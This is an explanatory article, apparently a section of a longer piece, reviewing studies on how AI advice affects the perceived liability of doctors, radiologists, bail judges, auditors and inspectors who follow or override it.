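In 2020, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was therefore rated less reasonable than one who gave the unusual dose on its advice. Legal scholars had instead expected that following unusual AI advice would increase a doctor's liability.

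Among US lay people, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points in the later experiment, only about a third as much as in the earlier one. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern still held. The effect may have been smaller because attitudes to AI had changed, or because the survey panel and wording were different.

German physicians gave slightly higher ratings, by an average of 0.5 points, when the AI agreed. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians considered both the AI's advice and standard care, but the choice of dose had no significant effect on their ratings (p = 0.23). The physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may differ from court-appointed experts.

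Hindsight may explain part of the penalty for overriding. Participants knew the patient had been harmed, so when the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, they could easily conclude that the AI had been right.

The ratings also leave out how often each choice harms patients, as both teams acknowledge. Suppose following the AI would harm 20% of patients and the doctor would be liable in 40% of those cases, while overriding it would harm 5% and the doctor would be liable in 70% of those. The doctor's risk of liability would then be 8% for following and 3.5% for overriding. A doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong can therefore be legally safer overriding it, even though jurors judge each failed override more harshly.

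### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues found a similar penalty for radiologists in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Lay participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality, which was a brain bleed for 652 participants and cancer for another 682. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. The table shows how many sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

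| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive findings are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher when the radiologist dismissed a correct AI finding than when no AI was used (p = 0.01). When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was not significantly lower than with no AI. The AI's agreement therefore gave the radiologist little protection unless participants also learned how rarely the AI missed something.

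Disclosing error rates helped radiologists more in the brain bleed case than in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that people often think AI gets everything right, and sympathise more with radiologists once they know it makes mistakes. But a 50% error rate also means half of the AI's positive findings are real, and a 50% chance of a brain bleed is a good reason to look again, so some jurors may have excused the radiologist too readily.

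Radiologists also seem to be blamed less for a missed finding when they read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up by the same team with 282 participants, in which the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

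The penalty for dismissing a flag gives radiologists a reason to follow up findings they doubt. If the flag is false, the patient has an unnecessary test, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a missed bleed. Baird points out that these tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

These studies measured the views of potential jurors, which may not predict how radiologists behave. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a 2026 evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a jury decides them.

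### Bail judges and the cost of a lenient mistake

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) provides evidence from real bail decisions in Kentucky, where a court officer phones a judge soon after an arrest, describes the case, and receives a decision within minutes. From March 2011, judges also had access to a risk level from a simple checklist, mostly about the defendant's criminal history. In June, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk but made no recommendation for those at high risk.

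The risk level was calculated the same way throughout, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. The data cover about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. In low- and moderate-risk cases, the rate of release without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than in high-risk cases. The law also began requiring judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this may explain part of the rise.

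To allow for this, Albright looked at cases just below the high-risk cutoff and estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. On that estimate, the recommendation itself accounts for an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40% of the starting rate. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognize as low-risk without a checklist.

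Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a lenient mistake, because the judge can point to the state's advice if a released defendant commits a crime. A needless detention, by contrast, rarely comes to light.

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail. The judge assigns a loss of 1 to an unnecessary detention and a loss of 3 to being blamed for misconduct after a lenient decision. The expected loss is then 0.6 (0.2 × 3) for leniency and 0.5 (0.5 × 1) for money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If an AI recommendation for leniency reduces the loss from blame to 2, the expected loss for leniency falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the risk of misconduct is the same.

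The data fit this explanation but do not prove it. Albright compares it with only one alternative, that recommendations influence judges by conveying predictions. Judges may also have wanted to comply with the legislature, or treated the recommendation as the normal choice. They had to give a reason for overriding it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Because the recommendation and this requirement were introduced together, the study cannot isolate the requirement's effect.

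Judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases with a lenient recommendation, so any protection from blame was far from decisive. The study also does not show that the additional lenient decisions were mistakes, as they would have to be to count as overreliance.

Evidence is also mixed from the mid-Atlantic city where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Fear of blame should make judges especially reluctant to release someone whom the algorithm recommends detaining. Yet they overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and only 12% of recommendations to release, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Their legal duty to release most defendants may have outweighed the fear. The blame explanation fits better with another finding, that some of these judges made harsher decisions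 after an unconnected defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Albright notes that such an arrest may increase public scrutiny of lenient judges.

In *The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it*, people read about apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. They held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed, but a human adviser reduced the decision-maker's perceived responsibility by about as much. The Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI marks was also linked to how responsible they considered the source.

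### Who asks auditors and inspectors for an explanation

None of these studies tested auditors or inspectors. The closest accounting research, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla's *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, concerns company managers. It argues that accountability often makes people work harder and decide better, but can also lead them to choose what they think someone else would prefer.

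That argument matters for auditors because they answer to several groups. An auditor who rejects the firm's AI may have to explain this to a partner. But an auditor who accepts the AI's evidence that a bank has overstated its profits has to defend it to the bank's management, and the auditors in the loan-loss experiment expected management to be harder to persuade with AI evidence. They therefore had to justify following the AI, so the model would predict resistance. This could be one reason the auditors discounted the AI's evidence, along with the wish to protect their sense of their own expertise. However, their expectations about management did not explain why the discount depended on the client's method.

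Food inspectors could face similar pressures in reverse. If an inspector skips a restaurant that the algorithm ranked as a high priority and its customers then fall ill, the ranking is evidence against the inspector, but an inspector who followed the ranking can cite it as a defence if the outbreak happens elsewhere.

An audit firm or inspection agency could test the effect of requiring explanations by randomly assigning staff to explain only overrides, every decision, or none. If the first group accepted more wrong advice than the other two, having to explain only overrides would be the likely cause. The test would also need to include correct advice, since having to explain every decision might also make staff reject more good recommendations.
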